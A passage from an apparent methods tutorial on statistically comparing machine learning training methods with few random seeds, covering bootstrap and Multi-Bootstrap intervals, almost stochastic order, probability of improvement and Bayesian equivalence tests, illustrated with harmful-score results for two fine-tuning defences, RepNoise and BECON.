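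The interquartile mean suits robustness less well than game scores. If a defence collapses in a fifth of its training runs, the interquartile mean on a single attack leaves out all of those runs, although a developer would probably care about them most. Agarwal and colleagues supplement it with performance profiles, which show the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. When the profiles of two algorithms cross, neither is better at every threshold. The profiles of RepNoise and BECON would cross, because one RepNoise run is better than every BECON run and the other two are worse.

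### What 100 runs per game revealed

To find out how unreliable published comparisons were, Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times each on every game in Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that limits training to two to three hours of play. They then drew small sets of these runs and treated each set as a separate study.

Several published medians were far too high or too low. The algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although the published figures rank OTR higher. Medians needed 50 to 100 runs per game to give reasonably narrow intervals, and they were biased when there were few runs. For another algorithm, SPR, the expected median with three runs differed by 0.05 from the expected median with 100 runs, while the interquartile mean differed by 0.006.

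Differences in scoring mattered too. The published score for an algorithm called CURL was the best of ten evaluations during training, whereas researchers usually score the finished agent. When Agarwal and colleagues used CURL's scoring method on DER, DER scored far higher than CURL's published result. Confidence intervals can't correct for this kind of mismatch.

They reanalysed other benchmarks using runs from the original researchers. On six robot control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, the claimed improvement of UCB-DrAC over PLR had a probability of improvement of only 40% to 50%. For many other claimed improvements, the probability was between 50% and 70%.

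Agarwal and colleagues prefer intervals to significance tests because readers tend to treat "not significant" as "no difference". But checking whether a bootstrap interval contains zero is also a significance test, and intervals that are too narrow raise its false positive rate.

### Does pooling make three runs enough?

Agarwal and colleagues support their advice with a coverage experiment, which measures how often an interval contains the true value. They trained DER another 100 times, giving 200 runs per game, then drew 10,000 small sets of these runs and counted how many of the 95% intervals contained the score based on all 200. For the median and the interquartile mean over 26 games, percentile intervals were too narrow with three runs per game but had good coverage from about ten. For the mean score on a single game, coverage was below 95% on many games even with 30 runs. They estimate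 that a single game needs at least 20 to 30 runs, and a summary over the whole suite needs 5 to 10.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Colas and colleagues warn about comparisons on one task, and Agarwal and colleagues share that concern. Pooling tasks helps because dozens of tasks give far more information about the size of the noise, and because a single unusual run no longer sets the end of the interval. But the bootstrap's estimate of the variance within each task is still (n − 1)/n times what it should be, so its estimate of the variance of the mean across tasks is too small by the same factor, however many tasks there are.

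The table gives the coverage of a 95% percentile bootstrap interval for the gap between two methods, calculated for normally distributed scores with equal variances. The last column is for a very large number of independently trained tasks.

| Runs of each method per task | One task | Mean over many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 81% | 89% |
| 5 | 88% | 92% |
| 10 | 92% | 94% |
| 20 | 94% | 94% |

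Pooling removes more than half of the error at three to five runs, which is consistent with the coverage experiment. The advice from Agarwal and colleagues is sound with ten runs per task, but with three, a nominal 95% interval has about 89% coverage, even under ideal conditions.

A robustness study usually can't use this argument. An Atari agent learns one game, so three runs on each of 26 games require 78 separate training runs. A robustness researcher typically trains three models and scores each under many attacks or shifts. This still amounts to three independent runs, because a model from a bad seed may do badly under all of them.

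RepNoise's first seed had by far the lowest harmful score at both attack settings. If a researcher averages the two settings and resamples the runs separately within each one, as in the stratified bootstrap, the standard error of the average gap is 5.9 points. Resampling whole runs, which keeps each run's two scores together, gives 8.2 points. The second figure is correct unless the researcher trained separate models for each setting.

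### Resampling test items as well as runs

All of these intervals apply to a fixed test set. To generalize to new test items from the same source, the researcher can resample the items too. In the two-level bootstrap that Knopov and Shvai examine, each repetition draws runs with replacement within each method, then draws one set of test items with replacement and uses it for every selected run of both methods. Because the methods share the items, an unusually hard set affects both, as it does in the real comparison.

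They tested this in the simulation described earlier, in which both methods detect unusual images and are scored by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a random unusual image gets a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one, multiplied here by 100 to put it on the same scale as accuracy. Every run used the same 4,000 test images.

When the standard deviation between seeds was one point, two-level intervals covered the true gap 83.5% of the time with two runs of each method and 94% to 95% of the time with five to eight. Intervals made by resampling only the images covered it about 53% of the time, regardless of the number of runs. When the standard deviation was only 0.2 points, the two-level intervals were too wide and covered the true gap 98% to 100% of the time.

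The good result at five runs is partly due to two errors that offset each other. Resampling runs understates the seed variance, but the two-level bootstrap also overcounts the noise specific to a particular run on a particular image. It counts this noise up to three times, once when it resamples runs, once when it resamples images and once through the combination. Knopov and Shvai varied the amount of this noise by changing how strongly different runs agreed about the same image. The figures above are for a correlation of 0.8. At 0.95, there was little of this noise to overcount, and coverage fell to 72.5% at two runs and 89.7% at five, close to the 67% and 88% for a bootstrap over runs alone.

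Knopov and Shvai compared two ways of training a joint energy-based model, an image classifier that also learns how typical an image is, with two runs of each. The first method scored 69.98 and 70.47, and the second scored 70.03 and 71.55. The differences between a run of the second method and a run of the first range from −0.4 to 1.6 points. The two-level bootstrap interval was −0.5 to 1.6, so resampling about 10,000 ordinary images and five sets of unusual ones barely widened it beyond that range. Welch's interval was much wider, at −3.2 to 4.3, even though it was only a 90% interval. Knopov and Shvai base their conclusion on Welch's interval and treat the bootstrap interval as an illustration.

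A two-level bootstrap for RepNoise and BECON would require each run's result on each of the 699 questions. It would probably change the intervals little, because the error from sampling questions is tiny compared with the differences between RepNoise's runs.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) presents the Multi-Bootstrap, a two-level bootstrap that resamples pretraining seeds and test examples. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues developed it for the collection of 25 pretrained BERT models that Knopov and Shvai later reanalysed. If each pretrained model has been fine-tuned several times, the procedure first averages that model's results, so that repeated fine-tuning doesn't count as extra independent runs.

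When both methods start from the same pretrained models, the paired bootstrap resamples the same seeds and examples for both. Otherwise, the unpaired bootstrap resamples seeds separately for each method but uses the same examples. If the older method has only one trained model, Sellam and colleagues advise calculating an interval for the new method and reporting where the older method's score falls within it. They advise interpreting the result cautiously, because one model gives no information about how much the older method varies.

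The p-value is the share of resampled gaps with the wrong sign. For RepNoise and BECON, 165 of the 729 gaps favour RepNoise, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.23. Welch's test gives about 0.25, so the two methods agree well near the middle of the distribution. With few runs, the bootstrap's errors are in the tails, where researchers look for significance.

Sellam and colleagues applied the Multi-Bootstrap to gender bias in models that work out which person a pronoun refers to. Their bias score is the correlation, over 60 occupations, between a model's errors and the real gender balance of each occupation. Among the 25 original models, the score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, so a researcher with only one model could have found a score anywhere in that range. Continuing the pretraining for 50,000 steps on text with swapped pronouns lowered the average from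 0.423 to 0.261. The paired Multi-Bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.001 for this drop.

They also pretrained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text. These had an average bias of 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models that only continued their pretraining.

| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who ignored the limited number of occupations would have reported a clear improvement. However, the p-value of 0.132 may be slightly too high. Judging by the three p-values, the variance with both levels resampled is about a third larger than the other two variances combined, which would happen if the procedure counted some noise more than once.

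Sellam and colleagues prove that the method becomes accurate as the numbers of seeds and test examples both grow. With 25 seeds, the factor (n − 1)/n lowers the standard error by only 2%. With three seeds, the method has all the problems of the ordinary bootstrap, and a large test set doesn't help.

### Better intervals for few runs

Multiplying each resampled gap's distance from the observed gap by √(n/(n − 1)) corrects the understated variance. For RepNoise and BECON, this widens the interval to [−13.5, 21.5]. That is still less than half as wide as Welch's interval, because the correction ignores the uncertainty in the standard deviations.

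Agarwal and colleagues suggest using a higher nominal confidence level, such as 99%, when there are only three runs. This can work for a summary over many tasks, but it helps little on a single task because the interval can't extend beyond the most extreme resample. They also tried bias-corrected and accelerated intervals, which adjust the percentiles for bias and skew. These have better theoretical properties in large samples but did worse than plain percentile intervals with few runs.

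The studentized bootstrap, also known as the bootstrap-t, tries to learn the right multiplier from the data. For each resample, the program calculates

t* = (resampled gap − observed gap) / standard error of the resampled gap.

The bootstrap-t method replaces the t-distribution in Welch's interval with the percentiles of t*, the t-statistic recomputed on each resample. This allows for skewed scores and an uncertain standard deviation, and it can work well with a moderate number of runs. It fails with three runs because one in nine RepNoise resamples consists of the same run three times and has a standard deviation of zero. The denominator of t* is then only BECON's small contribution, or zero if BECON's resample also repeats a single run. The resulting 95% interval for the 20-epoch gap runs from about −102 to 156 points, although no gap can exceed 100.

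With fewer than about ten runs per method, a t-based interval is safer than a bootstrap interval. Knopov and Shvai point out that an average over several test sets is still one number per run, so Welch's interval applies to it directly. The same is true of a model's mean harmful score over several attacks, or its worst score over a fixed number of them. The bootstrap is most useful for summaries that combine runs in more complex ways, such as an interquartile mean or a median over tasks, and having more than about ten runs matters most for those summaries.

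## Comparing whole distributions of runs with almost stochastic order

Welch's t-test and most bootstrap intervals compare two training methods by one summary, usually the mean. When the methods' scores have different distributions, which one looks better can depend on the summary chosen. *Deep Dominance* (Dror, Shlomov and Reichart, 2019) shows this with part-of-speech tagging, in which a model labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The paper reanalyses 3,898 scores for the Adam optimiser and 1,822 for the RMSprop optimiser, which Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych had collected for one network across many seeds and hyperparameter settings.

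| Percentage of words labelled correctly | Adam | RMSprop |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.24 | 91.90 |
| Median | 93.19 | 93.49 |
| Standard deviation | 6.04 | 9.20 |
| Worst run | 17.46 | 14.20 |
| Best run | 95.56 | 95.73 |

RMSprop has a slightly better median than Adam but a worse mean, apparently because its bad runs are worse or more frequent. Almost stochastic order compares all the runs of both methods at once, so we don't have to choose a summary such as the mean or median first.

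### Stochastic order

Method A is stochastically larger than method B if, for every score, A's runs are at least as likely as B's to exceed it. Erich Lehmann introduced the definition in 1955. If F(x) and G(x) are the shares of A's and B's runs that score x or less, the condition is F(x) ≤ G(x) for every x. In the performance profiles described earlier, this means A's curve never drops below B's.

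The same condition can be written with quantile functions. F⁻¹(t) is the score that a share t of A's runs fall at or below, so F⁻¹(0.5) is A's median. A is stochastically larger than B if F⁻¹(t) ≥ G⁻¹(t) for every t between 0 and 1. With equal numbers of runs, you can check this by sorting both sets of scores and comparing worst with worst, second worst with second worst, and so on. Neither RepNoise nor BECON is stochastically larger than the other, because RepNoise has both the best and the worst of the six runs.

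Real methods rarely satisfy such a strict condition. Dror and colleagues found stochastic order in only 5 of 510 comparisons between neural networks that tag words in text. They report using the Mann–Whitney test at the 0.05 level, but that test would find differences in about 25 of 510 comparisons even if the methods were identical, so they probably counted only the cases in which the order held exactly.

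### The violation ratio

Eustasio del Barrio and colleagues relaxed the condition in 2018 by measuring how badly it fails. Their violation ratio is the share of the squared distance between the two quantile functions that lies where the supposedly better method is worse:

ε(A over B) = ∫ (F⁻¹(t) − G⁻¹(t))² dt, over the t where F⁻¹(t) < G⁻¹(t), divided by ∫ (F⁻¹(t) − G⁻¹(t))² dt, over all t from 0 to 1.

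A ratio of 0 means that A is stochastically larger than B, and a ratio of 1 means that B is stochastically larger than A. The ratio for A over B and the ratio for B over A add up to 1.

With three runs of each method, the integrals become sums over the sorted runs. In the 20-epoch results of Nguyen and colleagues, a positive difference favours BECON.

| Rank | RepNoise | BECON | Difference | Squared |
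|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run | 15.74 | 24.57 | −8.83 | 78.0 |
| Middle run | 36.91 | 24.61 | 12.30 | 151.3 |
| Worst run | 44.35 | 27.47 | 16.88 | 284.9 |

BECON is worse only in the first row, so its violation ratio is 78.0 / 514.2, or 0.15. Dror and colleagues report a ratio of 0.016 for Adam over RMSprop.

Because the ratio uses squared differences, a few large gaps can outweigh many small ones. Suppose a new defence is one point better than an old one over 98% of the distribution, but 30 points worse in the worst 2%. The new defence's mean is 0.38 points higher. However, the squared distance is 0.98 where the new defence is better and 18 where it is worse, so the old defence has a violation ratio of only 0.05. This may be the right verdict for robustness, since a developer might well accept a one-point loss to avoid an occasional collapse, but the researcher should know that it depends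 on squaring the differences.

Large gaps count just as much when they come from unusually good runs. At the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, RepNoise again has one run that beats all three BECON runs and two that lose to all three, but its good run is now 23 points ahead of BECON's best, and BECON's violation ratio rises from 0.15 to 0.71.

### The test and its upper bound

A violation ratio from a few runs is only an estimate. The test for almost stochastic order therefore uses an upper bound on the true ratio:

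ε_min = ε + 1.645 × (standard deviation of ε across bootstrap resamples).

The factor 1.645 is the bell-curve value for 95% confidence. The null hypothesis is that the true ratio is at least some threshold τ, and A counts as almost stochastically dominant if ε_min is below τ. Dror and colleagues set τ at 0.5. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), whose software package *deep-significance* includes the test, recommend 0.2.

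BECON's ratio of 0.15 is below both thresholds, but its upper bound is not. Of the 27 possible resamples of RepNoise's runs, 8 leave out the first seed, which makes BECON's ratio 0, and one contains only the first seed, which makes it 1. Across all 729 combinations of resamples, the ratio's standard deviation is 0.25, so the upper bound is 0.15 + 1.645 × 0.25, or 0.56. The test therefore doesn't find BECON better, and neither does Welch's t-test. RepNoise's upper bound is 1.25, which is above the largest possible ratio, so the test doesn't find RepNoise better either.

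That outcome is possible because the bounds in the two directions add up to more than 1. The two ratios add up to 1, but each bound also adds a positive amount for uncertainty, and here the bounds add up to 1.81. Dror and colleagues rule the outcome out by writing that the bounds add up to 1, so that one method almost always wins, but this contradicts their own formula.

The bound also fails when every run of one method beats every run of the other. Every resample then gives a ratio of 0, so the standard deviation and the upper bound are both 0, however few runs there are. With two or three runs of each method, this can easily happen by chance even if the methods are identical. The bootstrap interval for the gap has the same weakness.

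### False positives and false negatives

Dror and colleagues support the test by noting that it produced a winner in all 510 comparisons, while requiring both a higher mean and a lower standard deviation produced one in only 49%. But one of the two ratios is nearly always below 0.5, and with hundreds or thousands of scores per method the bound is close to the ratio. Treating any bound below 0.5 as a win will therefore almost always produce a winner, whether or not the difference matters.

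They also checked for false positives by comparing 255 sets of scores with copies of themselves with a little random noise added. About 95% of the results lay between 0.40 and 0.63. This check leaves out seed noise, because each copy contains the same runs as the original, whereas a researcher compares two separate sets of runs. In another check, they split each set of scores in half at random 100 times and found an average ratio of 0.5. The average would be close to 0.5 even if every split wrongly showed a clear difference, since about half the ratios would be near 0 and half near 1.

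The simulations by Ulmer and colleagues are more informative because they drew two fresh samples each time. In the table, both methods have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation. The true gap is either zero or a third of a standard deviation, and all the tests are one-sided.

| Runs of each method | No gap: bound below 0.2 | No gap: bound below 0.5 | No gap: Student's t-test, p < 0.05 | Real gap: bound below 0.2 | Real gap: bound below 0.5 | Real gap: Student's t-test, p < 0.05 |
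|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0% | 21.6% | 4.8% | 13.0% | 35.0% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 20.4% | 5.5% | 13.2% | 39.6% | 16.4% |
| 15 | 4.2% | 19.0% | 5.9% | 16.0% | 51.4% | 23.1% |
| 20 | 2.8% | 17.0% | 4.6% | 15.2% | 55.6% | 26.8% |

Ulmer and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.2 because it gives about as many false positives as a p-value threshold of 0.05 and, in their view, an acceptable number of false negatives. The false positive rate also falls as runs are added, while a t-test's stays near 5%. They argue that avoiding false positives matters more in empirical research than avoiding false negatives.

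Almost stochastic order has less power than the t-test. With 20 runs, the t-test detected the real gap 27% of the time and almost stochastic order 15%, hardly more than it did with five runs. With five runs, as in most machine learning studies, its false positive rate was 6.0% for normal scores, 7.6% for skewed scores and 8.8% for scores with heavy tails, compared with about 5% for the t-test in each case. Each false positive rate comes from 500 simulations and has a standard error of about one percentage point.

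Ulmer and colleagues also simulated two-peaked scores, but those results are hard to interpret. Student's t-test had a false positive rate below 1% even with 20 runs, where it should be near 5%. This may be because each sample contained a fixed number of scores from each peak, which would make the sample means vary less than in random draws.

The test doesn't guarantee a 5% false positive rate for identical methods, because the true violation ratio is then zero divided by zero. The guarantee applies only with a large number of runs, when the distributions differ and the true ratio equals the threshold.

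### Reading any value below 0.5 as a win

The threshold matters in published work. *Kompetencer* (2022), which studies models that classify skills in Danish job advertisements, compares models with five seeds each and treats an upper bound below 0.5 as evidence that one is better. *NeuralSolver* (2024), which proposes a network for learning algorithms, also accepts values below 0.5, "although with less confidence".

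In the simulations with five runs, that rule has a false positive rate of 21.6% in one direction. For a researcher who would accept either method as the winner, the rate is about 43% when the methods are identical, compared with 12% at the threshold of 0.2. Both studies also apply the Bonferroni correction, which requires a higher confidence level when there are many comparisons. This raises the bounds and should reduce the error, although the simulations did not measure by how much.

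The rule is much riskier with the five scores that other researchers applied it to than with the thousands that Dror and colleagues had for some of their comparisons.

The package's own demonstration contains two very different bounds for the same comparison. Ulmer and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent to balance a pole on a cart, updating a helper network either every 10 steps or every 20. With ten runs of each setting, the upper bound for updating every 10 steps over every 20 steps was 0.02. In a later table that adds a third setting, the bound for the same pair is 1.0 in both directions. The Bonferroni correction can't explain the change, since it would raise 0.02 to no more than about 0.03. The table may come from different runs or contain an error.

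### A ratio of zero for any gap

Users can easily mistake a small violation ratio for a large improvement. Suppose both methods' scores are normally distributed, with true gap δ and standard deviations σ_A and σ_B. The difference between the quantile functions is

F⁻¹(t) − G⁻¹(t) = δ + (σ_A − σ_B) × z(t),

where z(t) is the corresponding quantile of the standard bell curve. If the standard deviations are equal, the last term disappears and the difference is δ everywhere. A is then ahead at every quantile, so its true violation ratio is exactly zero, whether it leads by 20 points or by a hundredth of a point. Given enough runs, the test would declare A dominant in either case.

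If the standard deviations differ, the ratio depends only on k, which is the size of the gap divided by the difference between the standard deviations. It works out as

ε = Φ(−k) − k φ(k) / (1 + k²),

where φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ the area to its left. The ratio is 0.5 when the means are equal, falls below 0.2 once k passes about 0.43, and is 0.04 at k = 1. For RepNoise and BECON after 20 epochs, k is 6.78 / 13.18, or 0.51, and the formula gives 0.16. The sorted runs gave 0.15.

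The formula is the same whether the method with the better mean has the smaller or the larger standard deviation. A new defence whose mean is 5 points better but whose standard deviation is 10 points larger has a true violation ratio of 0.17, which is low enough to count as dominant. Yet it does worse than the old defence at every quantile in the bottom 31% of the distribution.

A researcher who uses this test should therefore also report the gap in points and its confidence interval. For the harmful score, only the gap can be compared with the 5-point margin.

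### Probability of improvement

The probability of improvement is easier to interpret. It is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other. The usual estimate is the share of all pairs of runs that the first method wins, with ties counting half. For BECON at 20 epochs, that is 6 of 9 pairs, or 67%.

For normally distributed scores, the probability follows from the relative effect size d:

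P(A beats B) = Φ(δ / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)) = Φ(d / √2).

An effect of 0.5 corresponds to 64%, an effect of 1 to 76% and an effect of 2 to 92%. BECON's estimated effect of 0.64 corresponds to 67.5%, close to the percentage found by counting pairs.

If A is stochastically larger than B, its probability of improvement is above 50%, but a method can also have a probability above 50% without being stochastically larger, as BECON does, at least among the observed runs. The probability ignores the size of each win, so it is also 67% at the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, where BECON's violation ratio was 0.71. The two measures also give different results for the optimisers. Dror and colleagues report a Mann–Whitney p-value of 0.46 for Adam against RMSprop. With thousands of scores on each side, this puts the probability of improvement within about one percentage point of 50%, whereas the violation ratio of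 0.016 strongly favours Adam. Adam's advantage is confined to a small share of very bad runs, which hardly affect the count of wins.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend comparing two methods using this probability. The result must be significant, meaning that the lower end of a bootstrap confidence interval for the probability is above 50%, and meaningful, meaning that the upper end is above a threshold, for which they suggest 75%. They chose 75% because it separated random fluctuations from typical published improvements in their five case studies, which included image classification, image segmentation and two language tasks. For normal scores, it corresponds to a relative effect size of 0.95.

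The second condition is weaker than it sounds because it applies to the upper end of the interval, not the estimate. A method with an estimated probability of 65% and an interval from 52% to 78% would pass both conditions, even though the estimate is below 75%.

Bouthillier and colleagues simulated several decision rules based on the variation in their case studies. The approximate error rates were as follows.

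| Decision rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method, with a fixed minimum gap | 10% | 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, with the same minimum gap | Under 5% | 90% |
| Probability of improvement, from 50 runs | 5% | 30% |

The minimum gap was about two standard deviations, to match the average improvement on a website that tracks published results. Averaging 50 runs made the second rule worse at finding real improvements, because it still required that gap and the average no longer reached it by luck. The comparison favours the third rule partly because the other two don't adapt to the amount of noise. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge that a t-test does, but they did not include one in the simulation. They found that the third rule still performed reasonably well when the hyperparameters came from a single search, although they can't guarantee its error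 rate in that case.

For planning, they cite a formula that Gottfried Noether published in 1987 for the Mann–Whitney test. With equal numbers of runs, each method needs

n = (z_α + z_power)² / (6 × (P − 0.5)²)

runs, where P is the true probability of improvement. For P = 75%, a one-sided false positive rate of 5% and a power of 95%, the formula gives 29 runs of each method. With the two-sided test and 80% power used for the earlier run counts, it gives 21. A true probability of 67%, like the estimate for BECON, would require 48. The formula assumes that the two methods' scores have similar spreads, so 48 is probably too low for this pair.

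Three runs of each defence are too few to estimate the probability that BECON wins a pair. BECON wins every pair in the 8 bootstrap resamples that leave out RepNoise's first seed and loses every pair in the one that contains only that seed, so the 95% interval extends from 0% to 100%.

### Dominance tests for other problems

The violation ratio treats unusually good and unusually bad runs alike, which is a drawback when the main worry is a defence that sometimes collapses. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) also uses second-order stochastic dominance, which puts more weight on bad runs. A dominates B in this sense if, for every percentage p, the average of A's worst p% of runs is at least as good as the average of B's worst p%.

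BECON passes this check at 20 epochs, where it is ahead by 16.9 points on the worst run, 14.6 on the average of the worst two and 6.8 on the average of all three. At the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, it is ahead by 11.9 points on the worst run and 10.5 on the average of the worst two, but behind by 0.7 on the average of all three. So the second-order comparison favours BECON at the first setting and very nearly does at the second, whereas the ordinary violation ratio favours a different defence at each. These results describe only the six runs at each setting. Another RepNoise run as good as the first seed could change the result, and a significance test would need far more runs.

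With two models, a researcher can fix the threshold in advance, but with many models a single threshold may not produce a consistent ranking. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* therefore gives each model a violation ratio against all the others combined, then tests whether one model's ratio is lower than another's. This removes the threshold, but the ranking is relative, so the top model may not be much better than the rest.

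*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) addresses the problem that strict stochastic order leaves most methods unranked. In one of its examples, strict order ranked only two pairs of classifiers, and the same classifier was the worse one in both. Generalized stochastic dominance ranked many more pairs. Raising the tolerance for violations of strict order helped only a little, and some pairs stayed unranked at any tolerance. Neither generalized dominance nor a higher tolerance reduces the number of runs needed to compare just two training methods.

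## Bayesian comparison and tests of equivalence

A developer choosing between RepNoise and BECON may want to know how likely it is that BECON has the lower mean harmful score. Welch's p-value of 0.51 doesn't give this probability, because it is calculated assuming a true gap of zero. A Bayesian analysis gives it directly, but the researcher has to supply a prior, a distribution that describes which values were plausible before the runs. The developer may also want to know whether the two defences are about equally good, which can be assessed with either a Bayesian analysis or an equivalence test, a different kind of significance test.

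### The posterior for the gap

A Bayesian analysis multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed scores for each possible value of the true mean and standard deviation. Rescaling the product so that it adds up to 1 gives the posterior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value is given the observed scores.

A common vague prior treats all values of the mean as equally plausible. It does the same for the standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 1 and 2 points is as likely as one between 10 and 20. If the scores follow a bell curve, the posterior for a method's true mean is then

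true mean = x̄ + (s / √n) × T,

where T follows a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. To get the posterior for the gap, a program draws one plausible mean for each method, subtracts one from the other and repeats this many thousands of times.

For the runs at 20 epochs, RepNoise's posterior is centred on 32.3 with a scale of 8.6 points, and BECON's on 25.6 with a scale of 1.0. BECON has the lower mean in 74% of the posterior draws, so it has about a 0.74 probability of being the better defence on average. One minus the one-sided p-value from Welch's test is almost the same, at 0.75.

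The vague prior also allows impossible scores, leaving a probability of about 3% that RepNoise's mean harmful score is below zero. Restricting both means to between 0 and 100 raises BECON's probability from 0.74 to 0.76.

### The case against p-values

In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) argue that machine learning researchers should report posteriors instead of significance tests. They object first that researchers misread the p-value as the probability that the methods are equal. Computing that probability requires a prior, which a significance test doesn't use.

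They also argue that the null hypothesis is practically always false, because two different methods never have exactly the same accuracy. Enough data will therefore make even a tiny difference significant. They illustrate this with two simple classifiers, naive Bayes and AODE, which they compared on 54 datasets by cross-validation (training on nine tenths of the data, testing on the rest, and rotating). On a dataset about hepatitis, the p-value was 0.077 with 15 of the 100 results and 0.048 with all of them. The difference in accuracy was only 0.2 points.

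A large p-value does not show that two classifiers perform alike. Two other datasets gave p-values of 0.62 and 0.60, but only the first gives much reason to think that they do. Nearly all the differences between the classifiers were smaller than one point in the first dataset, while they were much more spread out in the second.

Their last main objection is that a p-value depends on the researcher's intentions. If one researcher planned ten runs and another planned to stop as soon as the result looked good, they should calculate different p-values from the same ten scores, but their posteriors would be the same.

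Confidence intervals already deal with the second and third objections because they show the size of the gap and its uncertainty. The first objection is harder to answer without a prior.

### The region of practical equivalence

The posterior can also give the probability that a gap is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses a region of practical equivalence, which is the range of gaps within the margin on either side of zero. Benavoli and colleagues use one percentage point of accuracy for classifiers. The posterior then divides into three parts. With the 5-point margin for the harmful score, the results at 20 epochs are:

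| True gap | Probability |
|---|---|
| BECON better by more than 5 points | 0.57 |
| Within 5 points either way | 0.27 |
| RepNoise better by more than 5 points | 0.16 |

Benavoli and colleagues suggest drawing a conclusion only if one of the three probabilities is above 0.95. They derive this threshold from the loss assigned to each decision. If a wrong conclusion is 20 times as bad as no conclusion, then a conclusion is worth the risk only when its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 20. None of the three probabilities for RepNoise and BECON comes close to 0.95. But a developer who has to release one of the two models must choose anyway, and if only the mean harmful score matters, BECON is the better choice even at these probabilities.

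The rule was applied to 540 comparisons, one for each of ten pairs of classifiers on each of the 54 datasets. The table compares its decisions with those of a significance test at the 0.05 level.

| Significance test | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

The rule confirmed 71% of the significant differences and found equivalence in 74 (22%) of the nonsignificant comparisons. However, 40 of those 74 come from one pair, a decision tree and a slightly modified version of it. For the other nine pairs, the rule found equivalence in 34 of 291 nonsignificant comparisons, or 12%.

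The posteriors in these comparisons come from the Bayesian correlated t-test on the differences between paired results. The posterior for the true gap is a t-distribution centred on the mean difference. Cross-validation reuses data across many training runs, so the distribution's scale is the corrected standard error that Fuchs and Kreiss used for their overlapping data splits. Benavoli and colleagues set the correlation ρ to the share of the data held out for testing, here 0.1. On one dataset the correction reduces the t-statistic from 12.3 to 3.5.

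Runs that differ only in their training seed are independent, so the correlation ρ should be zero. With 30 paired runs, leaving ρ at 0.1 would make the posterior scale about twice as large as it should be. The scale would also never fall below a third of the standard deviation of the differences, however many runs were added.

### How the prior changes a three-run result

The prior hardly affects the posterior when there are many runs, but with three runs the prior for the standard deviation matters a great deal, because the runs contain so little information about it.

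A researcher who knows roughly how much similar methods vary can use that knowledge. Suppose earlier experiments suggest a standard deviation of s₀, and the researcher gives this value as much weight as an estimate with ν₀ degrees of freedom. The analysis then replaces the observed variance with a weighted average,

updated variance = (ν₀ s₀² + (n − 1) s²) / (ν₀ + n − 1),

and uses a t-distribution with ν₀ + n − 1 degrees of freedom. The table shows the effect of five different priors on the same six scores. The last two have a ν₀ of 4, the weight of a standard deviation from five earlier runs.

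| Prior for the standard deviation | Probability that BECON has the lower mean |
|---|---|
| Vague, on a logarithmic scale | 0.74 |
| Vague, on the ordinary scale | 0.65 |
| Vague, with the same value for both methods | 0.76 |
| About 5 points | 0.85 |
| About 15 points | 0.71 |

The vague priors in the first two rows differ only in whether they are uniform on the logarithm of the standard deviation or on the standard deviation itself. Neither is based on knowledge of these defences, yet the probability changes by nine percentage points between them. The prior that is uniform on the standard deviation itself gives more weight to very large values, which three runs can't rule out.

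BECON does best under the prior of 5 points because this prior attributes part of RepNoise's variation to chance. It lowers RepNoise's estimated standard deviation from 14.8 to 9.5, though it also raises BECON's from 1.7 to 4.2. A researcher could defend this prior if it came from many runs of comparable defences under the same attack, but not if they chose it after seeing the scores. None of the five priors brings the probability near 0.95.

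The effect shrinks as the number of runs grows. With 20 runs of each method, a prior equivalent to five earlier runs contributes 4 of the 23 degrees of freedom, compared with 4 of 6 here.

### Pooling over several tasks

A researcher who tests two methods on several tasks can estimate the standard deviation from all the tasks together instead of borrowing it from earlier work. If ten tasks with three runs each had the same standard deviation, pooling them would give 20 degrees of freedom instead of 2, and the 95% interval for a method's mean would extend 2.1 standard errors either side instead of 4.3.

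Results often vary much more on some tasks than on others, as they did for the BERT models in the reanalysis by Knopov and Shvai. Completely pooling the models' standard deviations on the three language tasks gives 3.5 points, which is 17 times the standard deviation on MNLI and little more than half the standard deviation on RTE. A hierarchical model avoids this by treating the tasks' standard deviations as draws from a common distribution and estimating the spread of that distribution from the data. The more alike the tasks' standard deviations are, the more the model pulls their estimates together.

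The hierarchical model in *Time for a Change* pools the gaps. It assumes that the true gap on dataset i is a draw from a t-distribution,

μ_i ~ t(μ₀, σ₀, ν),

where μ₀ is the average gap over all datasets of this kind, σ₀ measures how much gaps differ between datasets, and ν controls how common unusual datasets are. The model estimates all of these together. It pulls each dataset's gap towards the average, and pulls harder when that dataset's results are noisy. It can also predict the gap on a new dataset.

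This model describes the datasets' standard deviations as draws from a common distribution, but it does not pool them. It gives each one a uniform prior between zero and a very large fixed limit, so one dataset's results provide no information about the noise in another's. This prior was harmless for Benavoli and colleagues, who had 100 results per dataset. With three runs, though, the same prior (second row of the table above) makes the 95% interval for a single task about four times as wide as the usual t interval, unless the other tasks' gaps narrow it. A researcher with three runs per task should therefore let the model also estimate the distribution of the standard deviations.

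Pooling the two attack settings for RepNoise and BECON as if they were separate tasks would add almost no information. In the results that Nguyen and colleagues report, RepNoise's three scores at one setting correlate at 0.99 with its scores at the other.

### Objections to the Bayesian approach

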